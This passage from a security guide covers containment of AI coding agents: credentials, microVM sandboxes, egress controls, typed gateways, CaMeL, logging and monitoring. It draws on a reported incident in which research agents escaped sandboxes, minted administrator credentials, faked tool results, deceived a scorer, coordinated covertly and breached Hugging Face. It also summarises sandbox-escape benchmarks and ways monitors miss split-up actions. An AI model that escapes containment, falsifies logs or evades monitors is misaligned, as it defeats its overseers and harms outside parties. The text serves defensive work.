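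A credential should also expire when the job ends. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access allows keys that last up to seven days. That is more than enough time for a capable attacker, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. A credential tied to one run of the coding agent would last only 100 minutes. After that December date, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in that tier. It recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the system it runs on and receives a temporary credential.

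Expiry doesn't limit an agent that can issue itself new credentials. On 19 July, some of OpenAI's agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used it to create new administrator credentials. Signing keys therefore have to be even harder for the agent to reach than the credentials they create. The joint guidance also says that agents must not change their own privileges, or pass them to other agents without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave it.

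Passwords for other systems should stay outside the agent's environment. When the agent needs to use such a system, it can send its request to the tool gateway, which adds the password, forwards the request and returns only the result. The agent can still make a harmful request, but it can't copy the password or use it after the run ends. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Monitoring credentials should be among the first that a company moves out of an agent's reach.

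Complete mediation applies to these credentials too, since the joint guidance warns that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.

### Whose text the agent is reading

In the first IBM test, an outsider who could only view code and open bug reports ran commands on the assistant's server by hiding instructions in a bug report. The assistant followed the instructions using its own permissions, which made it a confused deputy of the kind David C describes.

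*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that outside content must not be able to expand an agent's permissions. That wouldn't have been enough here, because the assistant already had permission to run commands. A stricter rule is that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is reading. The permissions left to a run are then those that appear in every one of these sets:

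permissions the task needs ∩ permissions of the user ∩ permissions of each author whose text the run has read

The agent's permissions can only shrink as it reads more. After reading the outsider's bug report, the assistant could view code and write a comment, because the outsider could do both, but it could not run commands on the server.

The text stays in the model's context, so the restriction has to last until the run ends. Nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a model's input influenced which parts of its output, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that, for now, we can only assume the output depends on everything the model was given. A signature on a document doesn't solve this, because it proves who wrote the text, not that the text is safe.

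Applied literally, the rule would make the coding agent useless. Nearly every run reads documentation from public packages, whose authors have no right to see the company's private code, so the agent would lose access to the repository it was repairing. One way round this is to have an agent with no privileges read the documentation and return an answer in a fixed form, such as a version number, to a second agent that does the repair. The form has to be narrow because a free-text summary could pass on an instruction hidden in the documentation.

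The company could also relax the rule for actions it can easily undo. A run that has read outside text could keep its disposable copy of the repository and its ability to propose changes, but lose access to secrets, other repositories and outside connections. Since almost every run will read such text, starting all of them with the reduced permissions is simpler.

### Permissions that change as the work goes on

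A phone app does roughly the same things every day, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent gets its task in ordinary language and often finds out what the task requires only by doing it. Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to "fix the failing payments test". The agent reads the payments code, runs the test and finds that a package is out of date. The new version expects a different database layout, so the agent now needs to change a test database, and perhaps code in a second repository. It is reasonable for the agent to request access for each of these steps, but granting all of it in advance for every run would recreate the broad access the company has just removed.

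According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, having another model read the task and write a suitable policy is unsatisfactory as a security control. The model can misread the task, and an attacker can influence the model. Even the instruction "do not share sensitive data" requires someone to decide what counts as sensitive.

A company can still limit the damage from a badly written policy. Administrators can set a fixed maximum set of permissions for each type of task, such as repairing a test or updating a package, and let a model choose a smaller set within it. If the model chooses badly, the damage can't exceed what the administrators have already accepted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that narrowing a policy keeps all its earlier prohibitions in force, provided that the rules keep their meaning and the system enforces them correctly. The model can therefore safely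 narrow its permissions at any time, but it must not be able to widen them itself.

The company should decide requests for more access using facts it can check without relying on the agent's explanation, which may come from a poisoned document. The gateway can confirm that a package is on the approved list, or that the engineer who assigned the task may change the second repository. Requests that no rule covers go to a person. Each new permission should expire with the run. The company also has to repeat the check for combinations of permissions, because several small additions can together complete a path that no single addition would.

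The joint guidance also recommends giving a new agent little access at first and expanding it in phases. This works well for finding common faults while they can do little damage. But the company can't infer from clean runs how the agent would behave with permissions it has not yet had, so it has to reassess the worst possible outcome before each expansion.

### The coding agent before and after

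Suppose the company has 40 repositories and first set up the agent for convenience. The table shows the agent's initial permissions and those that remain after the review.

| Permission | Before | Worst outcome before | After | Worst outcome after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read and change all 40 repositories | Theft or sabotage of every product | Read one repository and edit a disposable copy | Theft of one repository, if the agent finds a way out |
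| Database password | Stored in the sandbox | Theft or deletion of all customer data | Removed; tests use invented data | None by this route |
| Package mirror | One shared account that can add files | Runs exchange notes and break through to the internet | Separate identity for each run, approved packages only, no adding files | Break-in through an unknown flaw |
| Internet | Any address | Anything the agent can read leaves the company | No direct access | Leak through a service it can still use |
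| Build system | Tests proposals with the release key present | Harmful code reaches customers without approval | Tests proposals without keys or internet access | Harmful change that a reviewer accepts |
| Agent's credential | One key for all runs, valid for a year | Thief acts as the agent for up to a year | One per run, expiring when the run ends | Misuse for up to 100 minutes |

The package mirror is the hardest item to deal with, because the agent needs it and may be able to break into it. The mirror therefore needs its own permission review. If it holds no passwords and can connect only to a few named package registries, an agent that breaks into it gains much less than OpenAI's agents did.

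Some work will become slower, because a change that affects two repositories now needs either two runs or a special grant. If this happens often, engineers will complain, and the company should respond by creating a task type with access to those two repositories. Restoring access to all 40 would make the worst outcome as bad as before.

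## Building technical boundaries that do not depend on the model

The company's shortened list of permissions offers protection only when something outside the model enforces it. Isolation limits what the agent's code can access on its own machine, network controls limit where data can go, and action checks limit what the agent can ask other systems to do.

Suppose the coding agent is repairing the payments test and needs a newer version of a package.

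1. The agent program, which runs in the sandbox, turns the model's output into a request to install version 2.4.
2. The request leaves the sandbox by the only available network route, which leads to the tool gateway.
3. The gateway checks that this run may install packages and that version 2.4 is on the approved list.
4. The package mirror supplies the files, and the gateway passes them into the sandbox.
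5. The package's installation script runs in the sandbox.

Isolation still matters at the last step, because an approved package can contain harmful code that the company's review missed.

### Containers and virtual machines

An operating system's kernel controls a computer's memory, files and devices. Containers share the kernel of the computer they run on, called the host. A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent in a container may be able to take over the host through a single flaw in the shared kernel, whereas an agent in a VM normally has to get past the hypervisor as well.

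*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) also covers two designs that fall between these. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host, while a microVM is a VM with most of its features removed. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, argues that microVMs are stronger than containers because the agent interacts only with its own cut-down kernel and cannot reach the host's kernel directly. Amazon uses a microVM called Firecracker to run its cloud customers' code.

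Sharing a kernel looks much riskier than it did a year ago. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports that one automated search found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program gain administrator rights. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. OpenAI's system also wrote a patch for each flaw. Some of these flaws probably can't be reached from inside a well-configured container, but a single reachable flaw is enough for an attacker.

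### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford published *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a test of whether models can break out of containers. Each of its 18 scenarios has a known weakness planted in it. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that starts and configures a container, and six the kernel.

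In the test, the agent works in a container inside a VM, and the flag is in the VM but outside the container. An agent that breaks out of the container can read the flag, but it is still inside the VM. The researchers told the agents to escape but did not tell them which weakness was present, and nobody was monitoring for intrusions.

Each model had five attempts at each scenario, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The large models usually succeeded when the container was misconfigured, for example with too many privileges or an exposed control interface. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty, which included some known software flaws. No model succeeded at the two hardest levels. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

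GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts, but the newer GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made GPT-5.2 less skilled as an agent. Unwillingness may also explain part of the drop, because GPT-5.2 initially refused four of the scenarios and stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only around $1. This pattern is an average over many weaknesses, so success on any one may not rise smoothly.

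The original scores are out of date. Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, which broke out at least once in every scenario. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The benchmark is still useful for finding badly configured containers, but it no longer measures the limit of the best models' ability to break out. It also left out attacks on hypervisors, so it provides little evidence of how well a VM would hold.

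### Treating the host as a target

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which a researcher at the security firm asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape an ordinary VM on a Linux computer. The model succeeded three times, the third after the researcher had rebuilt the VM software from its latest source code. It did not escape a Firecracker microVM, although it crashed the machine. The experiment used one computer with some hardware protections turned off, and the researcher thinks the model might have escaped Firecracker with more time. Still, the result is a good reason to choose a microVM over a general-purpose VM and to install updates quickly.

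Marchand and colleagues cite NCSC advice to use hypervisor isolation as a minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. The company can follow this advice by running each agent in its own microVM. It should also assume that an agent will occasionally reach the host, because whoever controls the host can usually control every sandbox on it. The host should therefore hold no passwords, and the gateway and policy should be on other machines. If ten of the company's 70 or so simultaneous runs share a host, an agent that takes it over can reach the other nine. Grouping runs on each host by repository would at least limit any theft to that repository.

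*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that does not trust the host. It puts the agent in one VM and the policy checks in another, and the processor protects each VM's memory from the other VM and from the host. The agent's VM has only two links to the outside, one for network traffic and one for files. Both go through the checking VM, which also holds the credentials and writes the log. The checks keep working even if the agent has taken over its own VM's kernel and the host is malicious, provided that the processor, its firmware and the checking VM have not failed.

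In tests on a development board, file performance and the speed of short messages fell by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. Airlock does not prevent an agent from misusing a permitted action, and Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to block every hidden signal a program can send through timing.

### Closing the routes out

The company should block every connection out of the sandbox by default and open only those the agent needs. For each service the agent can reach, the company has to ask what that service can do on the agent's behalf.

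| Service | Why the agent needs it | How it could become a way out | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | To get new packages | It can fetch things from the internet | Accept only a package name and version, never an address or a file |
| Name server | To find other machines | It can pass unknown names to outside servers | Answer only for a short list of internal names |
| Model provider | To run the model | It receives whatever text the agent program sends | Allow one address, with the company's own key added by the proxy |
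| Code store | To propose changes | Build systems and people outside the sandbox read the proposals | Build without keys or internet access |

OpenAI's package service was an opening of this kind. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". Keirstead would have required them to ask a person or another agent to put the packages in a read-only location, and said that high-security tests often use a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction.

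A data diode would not suit the company's agent, because the agent's proposed changes have to come out and the model runs on the provider's servers. Keirstead's read-only location is more practical. The company could copy all approved packages into the mirror each night and disconnect the mirror from the internet while agents are using it. A new security fix might then arrive up to a day late, unless someone brings it in by hand.

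The company also needs a second network control that does not depend on the sandbox. On 9 July, one of the agents in the Hugging Face incident gained administrator rights on the VM around its sandbox. According to OpenAI, the outbound network controls still stopped it from reaching the internet directly, so it had to go through the package service. The two controls should have different administrators and credentials, because one stolen login could otherwise disable both.

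An agent must also be unable to change its own limits. On 19 July, agents that had obtained powerful credentials created load balancers, which pass incoming traffic on to other machines, and may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal system to the internet. The account that runs the coding agent should not have permission to create network connections or edit firewall rules. A separate system that the agent can't reach should make those changes.

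### Checking each action

The agent takes a million actions a day, but most of them read files or run tests inside a disposable sandbox. The gateway has to check only the requests that cross the sandbox's boundary.

Those requests are much easier to check if they are typed, meaning each has a fixed set of fields and each field accepts only certain values. A request to install a package, for example, has fields for the repository, package name and version. The gateway looks up each value in an allowlist and rejects the request if any value is not listed. A free-text command could express the same request, but the gateway would have to work out everything the command might do.

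Typed requests also limit how much information can leak. A field that accepts only the name of one of 1,000 approved packages carries at most about 10 bits, or little more than one letter of text, while a free-text field could carry a whole source file.

The gateway is also a target, because the agent can send it anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the gateway to an operating system's kernel, which must safely handle any request from a hostile program. A short program that accepts a few fixed request formats is easier to secure than one that interprets commands.

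An approval can also become invalid before the action takes effect, for example if someone removes version 2.4 from the approved list just after the gateway has checked it. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a mechanism that ties each approval to one exact action and to the permissions and policy in force at the time. Each approval works only once, and the mechanism repeats the check when the action is about to take effect. Of the 10,302 approved actions in one experiment, 4,403 had since become invalid. A check made only at approval time let all 4,403 through, while Shu's mechanism blocked them all and allowed all 5,899 actions that were still valid.

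It did less well on scenarios from other researchers, where 25% of the attacks still took effect. The mechanism can't enforce a condition that it neither records nor checks. CONTINUITY, another system, stopped every attack in these scenarios, but the researchers had built them for that system.

Information flow control can enforce rules that depend on where data came from. It attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps that label attached as programs copy or combine the data. The company could label its source code "private" and let private data go only to the code store and the model provider. Since a model's output may depend on anything it has read, whatever it writes after seeing private code must also be labelled private. The company can still allow a typed package request out, because such a request can hold very little private data.

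### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) makes labels more useful by having separate models handle trusted instructions and untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes its parts. For example, if an engineer asks for a package to be updated to the version that its release notes recommend, the request is a trusted instruction and the release notes are untrusted text.

1. A planning model sees only the engineer's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the release notes, finds the recommended version, installs it and runs the tests.
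2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. The interpreter gives the release notes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for the version number.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records where it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's policies to the tagged values and blocks the call if a policy forbids it.

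An instruction hidden in the release notes never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step. It can only change the version number, and the policy can require that number to be on the approved list. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example in which an agent replies to an email. The quarantined model extracts only the sender's address, so text hidden in the email can't change the subject or body of the reply.

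Separating the models is not enough without the tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an injected instruction can still put private notes into a value that the plan then sends to someone. Tags can also miss an influence on the plan's decisions. If the plan installs the package only when the release notes mention a security fix, the release notes have affected whether the request is made, even though none of their text appears in it. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to cover such cases, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* does not analyse it.

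Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL was far more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that read untrusted content, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a much larger drop on newly generated cases.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
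|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not given |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa | 7.5% | 40% |

The percentages would fit a test of 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have let through one attack and PromptArmor, which screens text for injected instructions, would have let through three. Such a small difference could easily be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is far too large for that. The better argument for CaMeL is that a hidden instruction can't add a tool call, however it is worded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that defences which look for hidden instructions have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

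The planning model has to write its program before the untrusted text is read, which probably explains much of the lost task performance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that for some tasks the planner can't know the steps without seeing that text. Debugging is often like this, because the next step depends on the error message. In a variant of the design, the planner writes the plan one line at a time, which helps with some of these tasks. For the company, CaMeL suits routine package updates better than repairs to a failing test.

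### Layers that fail together

Suppose isolation, network controls and action checks each fail in 5% of attempts to get past them. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.05³ of attempts, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that a shared cause disables all three 1% of the time. The chance that everything fails becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0101

which is about 1%, or 81 times as high. The shared cause now accounts for almost all of the risk, so improving the individual layers makes hardly any difference.

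| Design | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.0125% |
| Three layers and a 1% shared cause | 1.012% |
| The same, with each layer's failure rate halved | 1.002% |
| The same, with a fourth 5% layer added instead | 1.001% |
| Three layers and a 0.1% shared cause | 0.112% |

If ten of the company's runs tried to get out each day, they would make 3,650 attempts a year. The company could expect a complete failure about once every two years if the layers were independent, but about 37 a year with the 1% shared cause, probably concentrated in the few days when that cause was present.

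The company should therefore look for anything its layers share. One administrator account might control both the sandbox and the firewall, or one faulty configuration file might set the rules for both. If the host, the gateway and the firewall all run Linux, one kernel flaw might affect all three.

Repeated attempts also make the layers less effective. If an agent can make 20 independent attempts at each layer, each with a 5% chance of success, and keep whatever progress it makes, its chance of getting past any one layer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and its chance of getting past all three is 26%. Starting each run in a fresh sandbox removes some of this progress, and stopping a run after its first suspicious attempt removes more.

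### How OpenAI rebuilt its test environment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required every run in the affected research environment to use a microVM from 20 July, and it initially blocked all outbound traffic. It also cut the agents off from the package service and later removed the service from that environment. The longer-term design addresses several weaknesses that the agents had exposed.

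| Weakness in July | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| Agents gained control of machines underneath their sandboxes | High-risk or untrusted code must run in a VM-based sandbox |
| The package service gave them a route to the internet | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach |
| A compromised service could get round the network limits | The sandbox and the wider cluster have separate network controls |
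| Agents created their own load balancers | Technical controls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries |

By August, OpenAI was also requiring stronger isolation for software that handles a model's output, because that output could contain an attack. For the company, this would include any program that reads the coding agent's test reports. OpenAI had designed the network controls so that compromising one workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet. It reported that the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

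Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that another incident occurred a month later, on 20 September, when an internal model used a badly configured name server to reach the internet during a training run. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. The new controls were supposed to stop a single configuration mistake from giving a model internet access. One mistake appears to have been enough here, although Constantin does not explain whether other controls also failed.

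In October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train on a stored copy of the web, with no live access. Anthropic had already cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company could similarly give the coding agent a stored copy of the documentation it uses most. Full isolation is harder, because OpenAI's tests still need some outside links so that staff can run and watch them.

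OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new design. According to Constantin, the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped microVMs by combining several flaws, and others sent signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the affected open-source projects and began monitoring for the hidden signals. It found no easy escape that its monitors would have missed, but it expects future models to find flaws it does not know about.

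### "A capable enough model will break any boundary"

The results from Trail of Bits and OpenAI support this objection, and the company would be unwise to assume that any one boundary will hold. But a boundary can still be useful if it makes an attack slower and easier to notice. Trail of Bits' agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch, while a run of the coding agent lasts an hour and forty minutes. The shorter run offers only limited protection, since the first attack crashed the researcher's computer after about an hour.

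Crashes at least make an attack visible. In SandboxEscapeBench, the sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues counted crashes as failures because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. A company that automatically restarts crashed sandboxes without investigating the cause would lose this advantage.

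Capable models can also strengthen boundaries, as OpenAI's 948 kernel patches show. A patch helps only once someone has installed it, and Trail of Bits' agent exploited some flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the researcher's version of Linux. The company should therefore be ready to update its hosts within days or, if it can't, to stop the agent.

An agent that breaks out onto a host with no stored passwords and no direct internet connection still has to defeat another control to do serious damage. The objection is decisive only where even a small chance of failure is unacceptable. A company that can't tolerate a 1% chance of losing its customer database should keep the database out of reach of every system the agent could take over.

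### "Strict boundaries make agents useless"

Some boundaries make agents much less useful. With CaMeL, for example, agents completed 27.5% of tasks. Shu found a smaller loss with a restrictive set of rules. The rules reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 1.6% to 0.1%, but also reduced completed tasks from 80.6% to 69.4%. A similar drop across the company's 1,000 daily runs would leave about 112 more tasks unfinished each day.

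Other boundaries interfere very little with an agent's work. Shu's mechanism for rechecking approvals had no effect on the number of tasks completed. It protects against outdated approvals, so it didn't reduce successful prompt injections either. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the slower network in Airlock to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

The designs that most reduce an agent's usefulness tend to restrict what the model can read or how it can plan. A microVM, a closed network and a typed gateway still let the agent read an error message and change its approach, so the company can use them for every run. It can then add a design like CaMeL for jobs whose steps it knows in advance.

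The company can also reduce the number of failed runs by checking what the gateway blocks. If 30 runs a day fail because they need the same harmless package, someone should review that package and add it to the approved list. Opening the network would also fix those 30 runs, but it would remove a layer of protection from the other 970.

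## Logging, detecting and stopping

Unless the company records what the gateway blocks, it won't notice that 30 runs needed the same harmless package. The same record may give the first sign that an agent is testing the boundary, and after an incident it is the main evidence of what the agent did. It can help prevent an incident only if a person or an automatic rule acts on it in time.

### What to record for each run

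Most of the coding agent's million daily actions stay inside the sandbox and never reach the gateway. But every action starts as output from the model, so the proxy that connects to the model provider can record all of the agent's requests. Sensors on the host can record which programs actually ran.

| Record | Where to capture it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task, model version, system prompt and policy version | Scheduler that starts the runs | What the run was supposed to do, and under which rules |
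| Text sent to the model, and its output | Proxy to the model provider | Whether a document contained a hidden instruction, and what the agent then requested |
| Tool requests, results, and the rule that allowed or blocked each one | Tool gateway | Whether the policy worked |
| Identities issued and permissions changed | Credential store | What the run could do at any moment |
| Connections, including blocked ones | Egress proxy | Where data may have gone |
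| Programs started and privileges gained | Host sensors | Whether the agent broke out of its sandbox |
| The model's reasoning, if available | Proxy to the model provider | Why the agent acted |

A company that rents its model may see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so it should be able to investigate an incident without relying on that reasoning.

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends checking an agent's own reports against system logs. METR's findings on the Hugging Face incident illustrate why, as some tool results were faked so that the transcript showed one command when the machine had run another. The agents could edit the logs inside their own containers, but METR was reading a separate record and found no sign that any agent had altered it afterwards. That record was still misleading because it had accurately copied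 the false results. If the company had only the agent program's account of a command, it could be misled in the same way, however securely it stored that account.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The gateway, proxies and host sensors should send their records to a log store on another machine, using credentials that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent should have no write access to the store. The joint guidance also recommends requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs, which would have stopped the insider in its firewall-log example.

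Dehghantanha recommends linking the records in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and each record's hash also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controlled the log store could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should copy the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes. The company can use the chain to detect altered records, but not events that were never recorded.

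Records should also be copied out of the agent's environment within seconds. OpenAI copied the contents of the agents' message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but could not rule it out.

If the log store stops responding, the gateway should fail closed. Otherwise an agent could overload the store, even by accident, much as OpenAI's agents brought down the package service with their traffic, and then act without being recorded.

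### Following events across runs

Each record needs the run's ID, its sequence number in that run, and the time from a synchronised clock. If one agent starts another, the second agent's records should also name the first. METR's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, with no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct the action times, and could check its method against only 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

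The company should also be able to search by object, so that an investigator can find every run that touched a particular file, package or address. Some incidents are hard to recognise without this. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one, but an oddly named folder in a package service looks like a mistake when seen in only one run. A rule that flags anything one run writes and an unrelated run later reads would have had a good chance of catching this early. The rule should produce few false alarms for the coding agent, because its runs rarely need to exchange files except through the repository.

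### Volume and privacy

Agent logs grow quickly, partly because the model receives much of the same text again at every step. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, each adding 5 kilobytes of new text to an input that averages 200 kilobytes. Storing the full input every time would take 200 gigabytes a day, or 73 terabytes a year. Storing only the new text would take 5 gigabytes a day, and an investigator could still rebuild the full input from it. The company can also store a package or document once and refer to it by its hash in later records.

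The log can still be hard to search even with cheaper storage. The joint guidance warns that much of an agent's log may be repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. The company can keep a short record of each action, with fixed fields, separate from the bulky text that explains it. Investigators would search the short records first and open the text only for relevant runs.

The log will also contain private source code, engineers' messages and perhaps customer data or passwords, which makes the log store attractive to thieves. Dehghantanha recommends collecting no more than necessary, masking secrets and restricting access. The gateway could replace each password with its own fixed code, so that investigators could tell when two runs had used the same password without learning it. The company could also have software scan every run and show staff only the runs it flags.

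Deleting old records protects privacy too, but incidents can go undiscovered for months. OpenAI has traced the first file that agents left in its package service to 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led it to stop the tests. A 30-day limit would have erased the first two months of evidence by then. The company might keep the full text for six months and the short action records for two years.

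### Measuring what the log leaves out

A log search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the log covers the relevant runs and the search would have detected a problem. Raftari (2026) compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and argues that organisations have to demonstrate both conditions. One of Raftari's examples is Anthropic's first transcript review, which overlooked the runs containing a fourth incident.

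Coverage figures can mislead when they cover only one kind of work. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents missed less than 0.1% of their traffic, mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. But OpenAI says its reasoning monitors had historically focused on that coding work and not on research workloads, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were research workloads. The missed coding traffic was also unrepresentative, because unusual set-ups are where a company is most likely to have left out other controls.

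The company can start by comparing the scheduler's list of runs with the log. If the scheduler started 1,000 runs yesterday and the log contains 997, someone needs to find the other three. They may have crashed, or an agent may have interfered with the logging. Someone also needs to investigate any gaps in the log's numbering within a run.

The next check is to sample events from one record and look for them in another. METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched its transcripts for the actions that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period. But most of their transcripts had small gaps, so the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of that activity. The company could trace 300 randomly chosen connections recorded by the egress proxy back to logged actions. If it found all 300, it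 could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing from the action log, by the same 3/n rule that applies to failed trials. The method cannot find events missing from both records, such as messages that agents exchanged somewhere METR had no data for.

The ways records are selected also affects what investigators find, because searching for known signs of an attack tends to find the parts they already understand. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, found by searching for any agent that had used the main board, and METR significantly revised its report.

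A poor search can miss incidents even when the records are complete. METR's automated search for faked tool results missed several cases that METR knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. The company can estimate its own miss rate by planting harmless test events, such as a blocked connection to a made-up address, and counting how many produce an alert.

### Telemetry, monitors and decoys

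Security telemetry is the stream of records that computers and networks produce about logins, connections and changes. Tools monitoring this telemetry raised the network-scan alert of 27 June, the 19 July alert about unusual identity-related requests, and AISI's alert about data leaving through Tor, and none of them required knowledge of language models.

Telemetry tends to detect misbehaviour late, when an agent is already scanning a network or using stolen credentials. It can also miss harm an agent does with its own permissions. OpenAI is extending its telemetry with a common baseline for logins, networks and system controls across its research environments, and with more sensors on host machines.

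A monitor that reads the agent's actions can sometimes react earlier. OpenAI's auto-review uses a second model to check tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. A monitor also has to consider actions together. SecurityBrief describes an OpenAI coding agent that split suspicious work into small steps so that no single step looked like a problem, and later switched to an acceptable approach.

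Reading the model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. In the July incident, the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing, including when they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. METR suspects they did so because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they had not learned to treat it as something a scorer would read. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) reports that reasoning monitors have worked well on current models, but warns that they may stop working with different training methods or further scaling. The company does not control its provider's training, so it should treat the reasoning as a useful extra source of information that may become less informative with any update.

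Language-model monitors can also be too trusting. METR's analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One played down a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository that an agent had submitted with an innocent-looking description. A second agent that METR had check the case suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. A monitor built on a different model may make different mistakes, though two models can still miss the same problem. The text a monitor reads may contain a prompt injection, so a monitor should be able to raise an alert or stop a run, but never to grant permission.

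Such monitoring can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credit on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. Those transcripts were far longer than the coding agent's runs, and METR investigated them in depth, so routine monitoring should cost much less per run. A company can reduce the cost further by having a cheap model read every transcript and a stronger one read only those the first model flags.

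Decoys are resources that no legitimate task should use, such as a fake database password. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research environment, and Raftari recommends that credentials within an agent's reach be synthetic or decoys unless the work requires real ones. The company has already removed the real database password from the sandbox, so it could leave a fake one there and raise an alert whenever anything tries to log in with it. Reading the file that contains the fake password shouldn't trigger the alert, because an agent may open it while searching the repository for something else.

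Decoys work best against an agent that searches widely. If a store contains 97 real credentials and 3 decoys, an agent that tries 5 at random has a 14% chance of hitting a decoy, while one that tries 50 has an 88% chance. An agent that knows which credential it needs may never touch a decoy.

| Source | What it assumes about the model | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Security telemetry | Harmful actions leave unusual traces, and the agent can't disable the sensors | Harm done with ordinary permissions |
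| Action monitor | Harm is recognisable from the actions, and the agent can't fool the monitor | Harm spread over many innocent-looking steps |
| Reasoning monitor | The model writes down what it is really planning | Reasoning that is missing, incomplete or misleading |
| Decoys | The agent will try what it finds and can't tell the decoy from the real thing | An agent that recognises decoys or goes straight to its target |

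Telemetry and decoys require the weakest assumptions about the model, so they should be in place first. Raftari predicts that combining action, network, identity and cross-run signals will detect coordination between agents earlier than either reasoning monitors or infrastructure alerts alone. That seems likely, but nobody has yet run the controlled experiments Raftari proposes to test it.

### OpenAI's test with hindsight

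OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The actual alert came eight days after the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents reasoned so openly about what they were doing.

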